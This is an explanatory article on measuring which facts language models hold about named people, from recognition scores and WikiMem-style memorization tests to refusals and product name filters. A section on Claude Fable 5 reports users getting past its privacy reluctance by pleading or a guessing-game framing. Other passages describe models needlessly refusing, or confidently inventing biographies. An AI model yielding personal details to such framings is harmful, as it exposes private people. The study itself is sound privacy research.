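The models' rankings of people were more stable, with a rank agreement of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models. The exception was the smallest model, whose ranking barely matched the others. Comparing rankings ignores how high a model's numbers are overall, so it gives better evidence of shared knowledge than comparing averages. It still doesn't test accuracy, because the experiment didn't grade the descriptions and included no invented names. A model averaging 90 may therefore know no more people than a model averaging 18, even though it claims to.

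For 185 of the people, the experimenters could compare the models' average confidence with monthly Wikipedia views. Famous people scored near the top, but confidence was only loosely related to views, and among rarely viewed people it ranged from very low to high. Occupation made little difference, except that athletes scored lower than other groups at broadly similar levels of fame.

The experimenters isolated the effect of a shared name by comparing German footballers whose names were unique on Wikidata, a public database of facts, with equally famous footballers who shared theirs with several other notable people. The shared name lowered recognition a little. These footballers were all notable enough to be in Wikidata. The effect could be larger for a private person, because a well-known namesake may account for nearly everything the model associates with the name.

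### What NameRank found

NameRank replaces the confidence number with a yes or no from the grader. A subject's score is the share of the 36 models that get a yes, so 0.25 means nine models recognized the subject. The 4,685 subjects fall into 54 groups, including Olympiad medalists, professors, chefs, podcasts and programming tools. Named machine-learning methods averaged 0.92 and open-source software projects 0.87, compared with 0.55 for computer science faculty and 0.40 for a sample of working researchers. People listed as authors on the GPT-5 report averaged 0.09.

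Across all the verdicts, the subject of the question explained 56% of the variation, and the model answering it explained 9%. The wide spread in confidence on In the Weights may therefore be due in large part to how readily different models claim knowledge. However, the two projects used different models and names, so these numbers don't prove it.

Among the 603 researchers in the NameRank analysis, citation counts explained only 22% of the variation in recognition scores. The typical error in predicting a researcher's score from citations was 88% as large as the spread of the scores. Adding the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each, raised the explained share to 28%. Li and Shi write that citations explain about a third of recognition, but that figure comes from Li's earlier study, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, which covered 345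 researchers.

Li's earlier study attributed the rest to how distinctive the name is, whether it is attached to a well-known tool or method, and how much people in the field write online. Researchers with common East Asian surnames were recognized about half as often. Having a Wikipedia article explained about 10% of the variation in the NameRank sample. These influences overlap, and neither study measures how much each contributes on its own. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because each score is based on 36 single answers.

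Where a researcher works seems to matter too. Faculty at MIT averaged 0.79 and at Berkeley 0.76, and both groups stayed ahead of faculty at two other California campuses when Li and Shi compared only researchers with similar citation counts, which they defined as 500 to 30,000. The MIT and Berkeley researchers could easily have had more citations within that range, so the comparison doesn't rule out that their work was better known. Li and Shi also found a difference between countries, 0.64 for faculty in the United States and 0.33 in China, but their sample included only eight people in China.

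*Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Liu, Elekes and colleagues, 2025) also found differences between groups when it tested how well models recognized scientists in a dataset of 100,000 physicists. Recognition rose with citations, but the models under-recognized women and researchers from Africa, Asia and Latin America. A tester should therefore expect a higher rate of misses for some people than for others, even when their careers are similar.

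### Do models know projects better than people?

The main claim of Li and Shi's paper is its title, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. The direct evidence is ten pairs, each a creator and something they created. In seven pairs, more models recognized the creation than the creator. For example, Tianshou, a software library for reinforcement learning, scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. The other three creators were leaders with reputations of their own. Andrej Karpathy scored higher than his nanoGPT, Demis Hassabis tied with Google DeepMind at 1.00, and Mira Murati scored 0.78 against 0.17 for her company, Thinking Machines Lab.

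Jarrett Ye, a developer of the flashcard-scheduling algorithm FSRS, tried NameRank on himself and two of his projects. Of 37 models, 31 recognized FSRS, 14 recognized him, and 10 recognized Thoughts Memo, a translation group he founded.

A commenter on Ye's post explained why such comparisons favor projects. Choosing a pair because the project is famous selects for a high project score, while the creator will usually score closer to the average. Most creators also have several projects, and comparing them with their best-known one gives projects an unfair advantage. A fair test would pick people at random, then pick one of each person's projects at random. Li and Shi didn't choose their ten pairs this way. Their group averages support the weaker claim that well-known tools are easier for models to recognize than typical researchers.

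Ye's result also conflicts with another of Li and Shi's findings. When they added a clause naming the project to the questions about 11 creators, recognition changed by an average of −0.01. They concluded that a prompt can't create recognition that isn't already in the weights. For Ye, the same kind of clause raised the number of models with a yes from 14 to 28. *A NameRank Case Study of Jarrett Ye and FSRS* (2026), which the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, reports that 14 models switched to a yes and none switched to a no.

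Part of the difference may be that most of the 11 creators were already well known, which left little room to improve. The least-known of them, Weng, gained 0.11. But the clause also lets a model pass without knowing Ye. A model that knows only the FSRS algorithm can write that its creator works on spaced repetition and that their work is part of the flashcard program Anki. Both statements are specific, true and absent from the question. A control that used the same clause, "the creator of FSRS", with an invented name would show how often the grader passes such answers, and so how many of the 28 models did this. Only ten models named Ye in their answers about FSRS itself, which suggests that few firmly linked it to its developer.

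### A worked probe

Suppose Orla's newspaper profile says that she built boats before she tuned pianos and that she restored the player piano in her town's old cinema. The tester puts both facts on a fact sheet, invents two control names, Signe Valdstrup and Aksel Vimstrup, and checks that a web search finds nobody with either name. For each of the three names, the tester asks the model ten times, in fresh sessions, what it knows about this person, "who tunes pianos". The question is otherwise identical for every name and allows the answer "unknown".

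The first model never answers "unknown". It typically describes Orla as a Danish piano technician who trained in Copenhagen and has a reputation for restoring historic instruments. The biography is fluent, and a generous grader might accept the historic instruments as a reference to the player piano. Counting the claims in all 30 made-up answers shows why that would be a mistake:

| Claim | Orla Venstrup | Signe Valdstrup | Aksel Vimstrup |
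|---|---|---|---|
| Is Danish | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Trained in Copenhagen | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Restores historic instruments | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Restored a cinema's player piano | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The model gives the same career to two people who don't exist. It predicts the nationality from the surnames and the other details from the trade, so even a true claim about Orla is no evidence that the model was trained on text about her.

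A second model answers "unknown" to all 20 questions about the controls. About Orla, it answers "unknown" five times, describes the university rower three times, and twice mentions a tuner who repaired the player piano in a cinema. The three answers about the rower get no credit, though they may be accurate. The two about the cinema get credit because neither the surname nor the trade suggests a cinema.

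Two controls are enough to show that a model is reciting a stock biography, but far too few to measure a false-positive rate. The evidence that the second model knows Orla therefore depends mostly on how unlikely a model would be to guess the detail about the cinema's player piano.

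## Measuring which personal facts a model ties to a name

A tester who can get a model's token probabilities for a chosen sentence can measure how strongly the model ties a detail, such as the cinema's player piano, to Orla Venstrup without waiting for the model to mention it. The tester writes a sentence that states the fact, computes the model's loss on it, and compares that with the loss on sentences about other facts and other people.

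*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces WikiMem, a method for finding which facts a model ties to a person's name. Someone has to identify these facts before anyone can ask for their removal, because a fact in a model's weights has no address to submit, as a web page does when people ask a search engine to stop showing it.

### How WikiMem scores a fact

Staufer divides a personal fact into a person, a property such as birthplace, and a value such as Aarhus. Staufer kept 243 Wikidata properties that each applied to at least 100 people. They range from occupation to blood type and criminal convictions. For each property, the tester needs a plain sentence with blanks for the person and the value, ten paraphrases of that sentence, and 100 false values taken from other people's entries.

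Suppose Orla was born in Aarhus. The tester completes "Orla Venstrup was born in" with Aarhus, then with each false birthplace in turn, and computes the loss every time. WikiMem adds up the loss over the tokens instead of averaging it, and N(h, v) stands for this total for the sentence about person h with value v. The words before the birthplace add the same amount for every candidate, so they don't affect the ranking. The made-up losses below count only the birthplace itself:

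| Birthplace | Loss after "This person was born in" | Loss after "Orla Venstrup was born in" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus | 6.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Copenhagen | 4.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Dublin | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Paris | 2.8 | 5.0 | −2.2 |

Replacing "this person" with Orla's name lowers the loss on Aarhus from 6.2 to 3.9. This raises its probability about tenfold (e^2.3), from about 0.2% to about 2%. Aarhus would rank third by the loss under Orla's name alone, because models write about Copenhagen and Dublin more often whoever the subject is. Subtracting the loss under "this person" corrects for this and puts Aarhus first.

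But a Danish surname would make Aarhus likelier for almost anyone. WikiMem therefore has a second correction. The tester repeats the measurement with scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod" for Jane Doe, and subtracts their average drop:

s(h, v) = [N(h₀, v) − N(h, v)] − α · average of [N(h₀, v) − N(h′, v)]

where h₀ is the generic subject, h′ is a scrambled name, and α sets the size of the correction. Staufer uses α = 1. The terms with h₀ then cancel, which leaves

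s(h, v) = average of N(h′, v) − N(h, v)

The full score therefore compares the real name only with its scrambled versions, and the generic subject doesn't affect it. If the scrambled names have an average loss of 4.9 on Aarhus, Orla's score is 1.0, which means her name makes Aarhus about 2.7 times as likely as a scrambled one does. This score probably still overstates what the model knows about her, because a scrambled name is a weaker clue to nationality or gender than a real one.

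WikiMem counts a fact as memorized if the true value gets the highest score of all the candidates. It also measures the strength of the association:

z = (Δ − μ) / σ

Δ is the true value's score minus the highest score among the false values. Each candidate has a corresponding difference, its own score minus the highest score among the other candidates, which is usually negative. The mean and standard deviation of these differences are μ and σ.

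Staufer tried the method on 15 open-weight models, using five basic properties of 200 people with Wikidata entries, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the true value came first in 38.8% of the sentences about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. Picking at random among about 100 values would succeed about 1% of the time. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, so they are much better documented than Orla.

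The result also depends on how many wordings must succeed. When one out of 11 was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%. Random picking would pass that looser test about 10% of the time if the wordings were independent. Adding true facts about the person to the sentence, which should help rule out namesakes, lowered the rates in every model. Staufer suspects that the extra context makes more continuations plausible, which lowers the probability of the true one.

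### Adapting the method to closed models

WikiMem can't run on closed chat services because they don't provide the loss on a chosen sentence. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapts WikiMem to this restriction in a browser tool called LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe).

LMP2 sends the model a sentence that stops two characters into the value, such as "Orla Venstrup was born in Aa", and instructs it to return only the corrected last word. The tool uses five wordings of each sentence and ends each wording once with the first two letters of the true value and once with each of 20 random letter pairs, which makes 105 questions for a fact with one true value. The random pairs replace WikiMem's false values.

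LMP2 then ranks the answers by a score that is 95% how often an answer occurred and 5% the average probability that the model gave it. The tool subtracts a generic-subject baseline from the probability. When a service offers no probabilities, each answer counts as a vote instead, and the vote counts as zero if the model gives the same answer about "Person". Neither adjustment changes the frequency part of the score, so an answer that the model gives about everybody can still rank first. LMP2 also reports a confidence between 0 and 1, which is high when one answer dominates.

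Two features of this design make the results hard to interpret. LMP2 drops the comparison with similar names, so it hardly corrects for what a model would guess about anyone with a name like Orla's. It also gives the model part of the answer. Luo and colleagues have a way to measure such hints, which in its basic form is

c = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer

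A correct answer counts as evidence of memorization only if c is below a chosen limit. If a model completes "bl" as "blue", c is 2/4, or 0.5. The random pairs don't hide this hint. Each of them contains a vowel, so "bl" appears only if the true answer begins with it.

Staufer and Morehouse's check on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the method's accuracy comes mostly from the true letters. With 20 random pairs, the true value came first in 53.5% of the sentences about well-known people, compared with 53.0% with no random pairs. WikiMem scored 47.4% on the same people and sentences.

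The two methods differed most on gender, where WikiMem scored 5.6% and LMP2 scored 53.9%. Staufer had earlier suggested that the low figure might come from safety training. The gap between the methods shows that the low figure depended at least partly on how the tester asked. LMP2's figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth, since a model given "fe" can hardly write anything but "female".

### Famous and invented people

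Staufer and Morehouse chose 50 features that apply to most people, including eye color, employer and parents' names, and tested eight models on them. Three were small open-weight models, and the other five, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok-3, were available through their owners' services. The researchers compared 100 famous people with 100 invented names.

In most models, confidence was clearly higher for the famous people. Some of this must come from memory. When Grok-3 named a famous person's mother, it was correct 71% of the time, compared with 2% for Ministral 8B. Both models got the same two-letter hints, so the hints can't explain the difference.

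It is unclear how many complete dates of birth GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced for famous people, because the scoring apparently gave credit for partial answers. The researchers scored 83% and 85% of the models' dates as correct, respectively, and point out that the chance of guessing a full date is less than one in 35,000. But their table also gives recall, the share of true values that a model found, as zero for the same dates. Three other models scored between 86% and 91% on phone numbers, although Staufer and Morehouse report that many models answer only "+1".

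Many models were also confidently wrong, for example in describing people as ambidextrous.

The invented names were not ideal controls either. The researchers combined first names and surnames from different countries to make sure that nobody had them. An Italian first name with a Japanese surname gives a model conflicting clues about language and birthplace, a conflict that most real names don't have. This may partly explain why the models were less confident about the invented people.

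### Results for 303 ordinary people

Staufer and Morehouse then had 303 adults from 19 EU countries use LMP2 on themselves. Each participant entered a full name, picked three of the 50 features, and judged the answers from GPT-4o, a model first released in 2024. The top answer was correct 45% of the time, and for 11 features it was correct at least 60% of the time. Participants also reported whether they had seen or put the information online:

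| Feature | Answers judged | Top answer correct | Information online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 107 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye color | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Hair color | 43 | 72% | 65% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 17% | 87% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 45 | 4% | 49% |

The first five rows are among the 11 features. The other six are facial hair, languages spoken, citizenship, place of education, awards received and the number of people the participant had killed. The count of 11 makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. GPT-4o gave the correct number of people killed for seven people out of eight, presumably by answering zero, and the result for awards rests on three people.

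Most of the features GPT-4o got right are easy to guess from a name or from what is common in the population. It did badly on occupation and academic degree, although most participants said theirs were online. If the model had mainly been recalling pages about the participants, it should have done much better on both.

Other results also suggest guessing rather than recall. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for those who thought it didn't. Accuracy was also slightly lower for people with rare names (45.6%) than for people with common ones (50.0%). If the answers came from memory, rare names should have had the higher accuracy, because fewer people share them.

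Staufer and Morehouse argue that inference doesn't fully explain the model's accuracy, because accuracy was 60.8% for information that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. But this comparison mixes different features. Gender is easy to guess and usually online, so it raises the first figure even if the model has never encountered the person. A fairer test would compare accuracy on one feature, such as hair color, between people whose hair color is online and people whose hair color isn't.

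### How much a name reveals

A model can often infer a person's gender from their name alone. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study that included Chinese names, two language models picked the more common gender for 94.4% and 95.7% of the unambiguous names they labeled. A score of 94% on gender, like GPT-4o's, therefore requires no information about the person beyond their name. For the most ambiguous names, every tool in the study was right only 51 to 52% of the time.

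Models can guess more sensitive traits too. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared models' guesses with the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina had reported. The best accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 68.2% for a standard statistical method based on surnames and addresses. Models also identified the religious sect of Lebanese voters 64.3% of the time. Accuracy reached 99.2% for Indian members of parliament who held seats reserved for particular groups, but the models may have recognized some of them because they are public figures.

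Some first names are stronger clues to a person's culture than others. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) told models that the user had one of 900 first names from 30 countries and asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. They measured how often the answers favored the name's culture and subtracted the rate for the same questions without a name. Korean and Russian names raised the rate by about 0.4 to 0.5 in a Llama model, while Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names lowered it slightly. A correct guess about a Korean person's language is therefore weaker evidence that the model remembers the person than a correct guess about a Brazilian's.

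When given no name, the models most often suggested Japanese and Indian things. So "this person" may not be a neutral subject either, and subtracting the loss measured with it could make some values look more closely tied to a name than they are.

### Separating memory from inference

Staufer and Morehouse checked whether GPT-4o simply gave the most common answer, such as brown eyes for everyone. A model doing that would be wrong about everyone with blue eyes, but GPT-4o's accuracy stayed fairly high for blue eyes and other less common traits. They call this analysis exploratory because some groups contained only one person, and they acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that GPT-4o used clues in the names.

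The result is evidence that the model doesn't give everyone the same answer, but it doesn't rule out guessing from names. Poland and Portugal were overrepresented among the participants. If a model answered "blue" for every Polish name and "brown" for every Portuguese one, and 60% of the people with Polish names had blue eyes and 80% of those with Portuguese names had brown, it would be right about most people in both groups without having seen a page about any of them. LMP2 also sent "bl" to the model whenever a participant had entered "blue", which further weakens the result.

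A better comparison uses the same fact and the same wording for the real name and for many control names that give the same clues. Orla's birthplace and her former trade show the difference, again with made-up losses:

| Fact | "This person" | Orla Venstrup | Matched invented names, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was born in Aarhus | 6.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Used to build boats | 9.0 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

Compared with "this person", Orla's name lowers the loss by 2.3 for both facts, making each about ten times as likely. But the invented names make Aarhus nearly as likely as hers does. Her name lowers the loss for Aarhus by only 0.2 more than they do, making it 1.2 times as likely. For boat building, the difference is 2.1, making it about eight times as likely, so this fact is much better evidence that the model learned something about her. With a few hundred invented names, the tester can also check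 how often one of them lowers the loss as much as Orla's by chance.

Facts that go against the clues in a name are also useful. Orla is a man's name in Denmark, so a model that guesses from her full name should usually call her a man. If it consistently calls her a woman, it may have learned something about her, or it may be relying on Orla being a woman's name in Ireland. Gender can't provide much evidence in any one case because there are only two likely answers.

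With an open model, the tester can run a stronger test by searching the training data and comparing people whose eye color appears there with similarly named people whose eye color doesn't. If the model is equally accurate for both groups, it is probably guessing. Planting invented facts in the training data at random, as *Hubble* does, gives an even cleaner comparison because only chance determines which facts the model sees.

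Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, list four possible sources of a correct answer. The model may have memorized a record about the person, inferred the fact from clues in the question, combined indirect information from its training data, or relied on what is common in the population. They argue that the output alone can't show which of these happened. That is true of a single answer, but comparing answers across matched names can show how much comes from the name and from what is common in the population. This comparison still can't distinguish one memorized record from several combined fragments.

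### Why a correct guess can still matter

A model's guess about a person can affect her even if the model has never seen a page about her. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant's religion, and the chatbot guesses correctly from her surname. No record about her has leaked, but the employer could now act on something she chose not to share. A wrong guess could harm her too, because the employer can't easily tell that it is a guess. Staufer and colleagues write that the harm often comes from attaching a claim to a named person, whether or not the claim is accurate.

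How much a guess reveals depends on how far it improves on what anyone would assume. An employer learns nothing new from a model that calls everybody heterosexual, even though it is right about most people. A model that can pick out members of a religious minority by name reveals much more, and can do so for thousands of people at little cost.

The participants who used LMP2 considered only 4% of the answers to be privacy violations, and only 5% of the correct ones. But few of them tested the features that worry people most. In a separate survey of 155 EU residents, the greatest concerns were phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions. Fewer than 3% of the LMP2 participants picked phone number or medical condition.

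Even so, 72% said they would want models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. The survey question first introduced the EU's "right to be forgotten", which may have encouraged people to say yes. Whether that right covers a model's guesses is a legal question. Participants' reasons included a sense of owning their data, fear of misuse and concern about errors, none of which depends on the model having memorized anything.

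## Why a model may say nothing about a person it has learned about

When a model answers "unknown" to every question about Orla Venstrup, the simplest explanation is that its weights hold nothing about her. Alternatively, the weights may hold a fact that the questions fail to bring out, post-training may have taught the model to decline such questions, or the product built around the model may block her name. In the last three cases the probe gives a false negative, and the tester can often find out which one applies by changing the question.

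### Facts that are stored but not recalled

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail to produce facts they have stored. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each fact.

To check whether a model had stored, or encoded, a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and had it continue. Assistants sometimes continue a text in an unexpected direction, so a second task replaced the last sentence with a question. The model answered each task eight times. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were correct.

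In the recall test, the model had to answer without the article. One question might be where the band Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse question would be which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Each question had two wordings, and the model had to get most of its answers right on both questions.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four recall questions correctly. The failure rate should be lower for a tester who needs only one correct detail about Orla. On the direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded.

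The encoding figure could also be too high if models can guess the answer from the article's text. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess, and the smallest model they tested, with a billion parameters, did not show encoding for 85% of them. So a weak model can't guess most of the answers from the text alone, though a stronger one may guess more of them.

Rare facts were much harder for Gemini 3 Pro to recall than to encode. It had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Calderon and colleagues argue that a fact gets harder to recall as the question departs from the conditions in which the model learned it. The surrounding text and the order of the two halves of the fact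 seem to matter more than the wording. The researchers found no significant difference between questions close to the article's phrasing and more natural ones.

A model may fail to answer "Who is Orla Venstrup?" because the question reverses the order in which it learned the fact. If the newspaper wrote "The man at the cinema's player piano turned out to be a woman, Orla Venstrup", the model learned to get from the piano to the name. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts on reverse questions, about nine points fewer than on direct ones. But when the researchers offered several answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder. The planted chat logs in *Hubble* showed a similar asymmetry. If the model doesn't recognize Orla's name, a tester should therefore also describe the piano and ask who played it, or offer her name among several plausible ones.

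Letting a model think, which means writing out its working before it answers, recovered 40–65% of the facts that models designed for thinking had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Thinking helped most where recall was worst, with Gemini 3 Pro gaining 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. It led to correct answers for at most about 20% of the facts that the models hadn't encoded, which suggests that it mostly helps a model find what it has stored. Even with thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed on 11–12% of all the facts. Thinking also makes it easier for a model to reason from clues in a name, so the tester has to run the control names with thinking on too.

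These numbers don't carry over directly to private people. Even an unpopular Wikipedia page belongs to a source that developers are likely to favor in training, and other sites often copy it. Orla's profile may have appeared once or not at all, and biographies inserted only once into the training data left almost no trace in the *Hubble* models. For someone like her, a model's silence is probably due to not having learned the facts much more often than it was in this study. The difficulty of recalling rare facts probably also applies to private people, and may well be worse for her.

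### How a model comes to decline

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" needs something inside it that triggers that reply. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many components, often called features. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of thing. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled a subject "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if the model got every fact wrong.

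One feature responded almost only to known subjects and another almost only to unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second. Amplifying the unknown-subject feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline nearly every question about unknown subjects, and could even make it decline one about a famous player. Amplifying the known-subject feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

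Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, and the same features controlled refusals in the assistant. Post-training had apparently repurposed an existing signal. The unknown-subject feature also made later parts of the network attend less to the name when retrieving facts about it. A model that treats Orla's name as unfamiliar may therefore be both more likely to decline and less able to retrieve what it has learned.

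Anthropic's researchers traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Features that promote a "can't answer" reply are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, while features for well-known names suppress them. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologized and declined to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

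This switch depends more on the name than on the fact in question, so it can lead to both wrong answers and needless refusals. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write, apparently because his name was familiar enough to suppress its tendency to decline. A name could also be too unfamiliar to suppress that tendency even when the weights hold a fact about the person. Anthropic's account is incomplete, however. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be very strong.

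*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found evidence of such false negatives for Polish athletes. Gemma-4-12B, a later Google model, declined to describe 24% of 42 well-known athletes. These athletes generally scored lower than the others on a measure of familiarity taken from the network's activity before it began to answer, and the measure separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.955.

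Brzezinka then pushed the model's activity toward "unfamiliar", and it declined all 42. Pushing the other way also ended refusals about little-known and invented athletes, but the model then wrote fluent biographies of them. Removing the refusal doesn't supply the missing knowledge, so answers obtained this way, like any others, need to be compared with answers about invented names.

Other models start from a different default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared each model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a reply like "I don't know":

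Δ(x) = z(best answering token) − z(best declining token)

Here z is the score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and a negative Δ means the model leans toward declining. The sign of Δ matched whether the model then answered or declined 97.6% of the time. In ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, earlier parts of the network tended to increase the leaning toward answering, and later parts reduced it, often by too little. On average, the models still leaned toward answering 27% of the questions that had no answer. Those questions were mostly about unknowable matters or passages with missing information, so the 27% isn't an error rate for unfamiliar names.

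*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a model's activity separated invented places from real ones perfectly, yet the same signal made words like "fictional" less likely and the opening of an invented answer more likely. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes two separate signals in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one for whether it will decline to answer and one for whether an attempted answer will be right. Knowing something and being willing to answer are therefore at least partly separate in these models, so a tester can't infer one from the other.

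### Caution about people

Some models decline to answer more often about people than about other subjects. When Brzezinka asked Gemma-4-12B about Polish writers, musicians, athletes and cities, it declined 52–64% of the time for each group of real people and 3% for cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a policy of caution about biographies. That is plausible, but the difference may also arise because it is easier to say something safe about any Polish city than about an obscure writer.

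The refusals were a poor guide to whether a person existed. In the experiment with athletes, the model refused to answer for 81% of the little-known real athletes and 64% of the invented ones. With 42 names in each group, that difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to treat a refusal as a sign that the person is absent from the data.

The largest models that Brzezinka tested from three other families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, never declined to answer in 1,600 responses each. With a model like that, a false negative looks like a confident biography of somebody else rather than a refusal.

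Developers' published rules explain only some refusals. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) instructs the assistant to decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is online. For public figures, the assistant may give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm, such as an official's office phone number but not a personal one. The rule clearly covers Orla's home address, but it is unclear whether it covers her trade, which a newspaper has printed. In another of the document's examples, the assistant even lists local real estate agents with their contact details. The rule is different for information that a user supplies, so if someone uploads an alumni directory, the assistant should extract the names and phone numbers on request.

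Anthropic states in its notice on model training that Claude's constitution, which sets out its intended values, includes individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude may need to weigh. The outcome depends on judgment, so readers can't tell from the notice whether Claude will decline a question about a particular person, such as a piano tuner.

Users' reports about Claude Fable 5 in 2026 suggest that this judgment can hide recognition. One user wrote that the model's visible reasoning sometimes showed that it knew of them, although it declined to say so in its answer. Another got correct personal details only after pleading with it repeatedly. A third recommended presenting the request as a guessing game in which mistakes were fine.

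These reports are anecdotes. The people who posted them were mostly active online, and they didn't run control names. At least one reply mentioned the user's current city, which suggests that the model had information from outside its weights. Pleading and guessing games also encourage the model to invent details, so a few correct ones could be luck.

The users offered two explanations. One had tried the names of several acquaintances and noticed that the model kept calling them private individuals in its reasoning, which suggested that Anthropic had trained it not to identify such people. Another thought it more likely that general training against making things up had made the model too reluctant to state anything it only faintly remembered. The success of the guessing game fits the second explanation better, because the game removes the penalty for being wrong without making anyone less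 private. The remarks about private individuals fit the first, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer. Both kinds of training could be contributing.

A tester can partly separate the two explanations by asking about an obscure person and an equally obscure non-personal subject, such as a village bridge mentioned in the same number of documents. If the cause is training against inventing facts, the model should decline to answer about equally often for both. More refusals about the person would point to a privacy rule. Finding well-matched pairs requires an open dataset, so the comparison will be rough for closed models.

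### Names that a product blocks

In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that it couldn't output the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reports that typing the name anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat, and that the names of two law professors had the same effect. The error appeared even when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. A filter that only searched the user's message for the name would have missed the reversed spelling, so something was probably checking the model's output.

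OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The Independent found that the problem was fixed within days, although several other names still triggered the error. When asked why it had been unable to write the name, ChatGPT listed possible reasons, including privacy concerns and incomplete datasets. It had no evident access to the actual cause, so a tester shouldn't treat such an explanation as evidence.

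Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which David Mayer the block was meant for. A filter that matches a name blocks output about everyone who has it, so a block meant for a university rower could also prevent the model from answering questions about a piano tuner with the same name.

The 2024 errors no longer occur, but people can still ask for details to be kept out of a product's answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, some privacy laws may entitle people to have personal information about them stop appearing in responses, for example because it is inaccurate or excessive. Removing information from responses doesn't necessarily remove it from the weights. If Orla has made such a request, ChatGPT's silence about her would be poor evidence about what the model learned.

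### Telling the causes apart

Suppose an assistant has told the tester nothing about Orla. A few cheap variations can narrow down the reason:

| Variation | Nothing stored | Stored but not recalled | Trained to decline | Name blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask it only to repeat her name | Repeats it | Repeats it | Usually repeats it | Error or missing name |
| Offer the true detail among false ones | Does no better than for control names | Often picks the true one | May decline, or pick the true one | Error if it must write her name |
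| Turn thinking on | Little change | Correct details may appear | May recognize her but still decline | Little change |
| Invite a guess | Guesses from her name and trade | May give a correct detail | More likely to give a correct detail | Error if it must write her name |

Real results will be less tidy than this. Post-training may make a model refuse even multiple-choice questions about people, and a block can silently replace a name instead of producing an error. Asking about the player piano without naming Orla may get around a name filter, but the filter may still catch the answer if it would include her name. The tester should repeat each variation in a fresh session, because an earlier refusal may make the model more likely to decline again.

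### What a negative answer supports

With only text answers, a tester can work out how much a blank should change the estimate. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model has stored the fact, and r the chance that the probe brings out a stored fact. If the probe never credits a fact that isn't stored, then

P(stored | no correct answer) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

The table starts from an even chance and borrows Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare Wikipedia facts. The last row makes the additional assumption that the model declines half the questions it could have answered:

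| Probe | r | Chance that the fact is stored after a blank |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 63% | 27% |
| Thinking on | 83% | 14% |
| Thinking on, but declines half the time | 42% | 37% |

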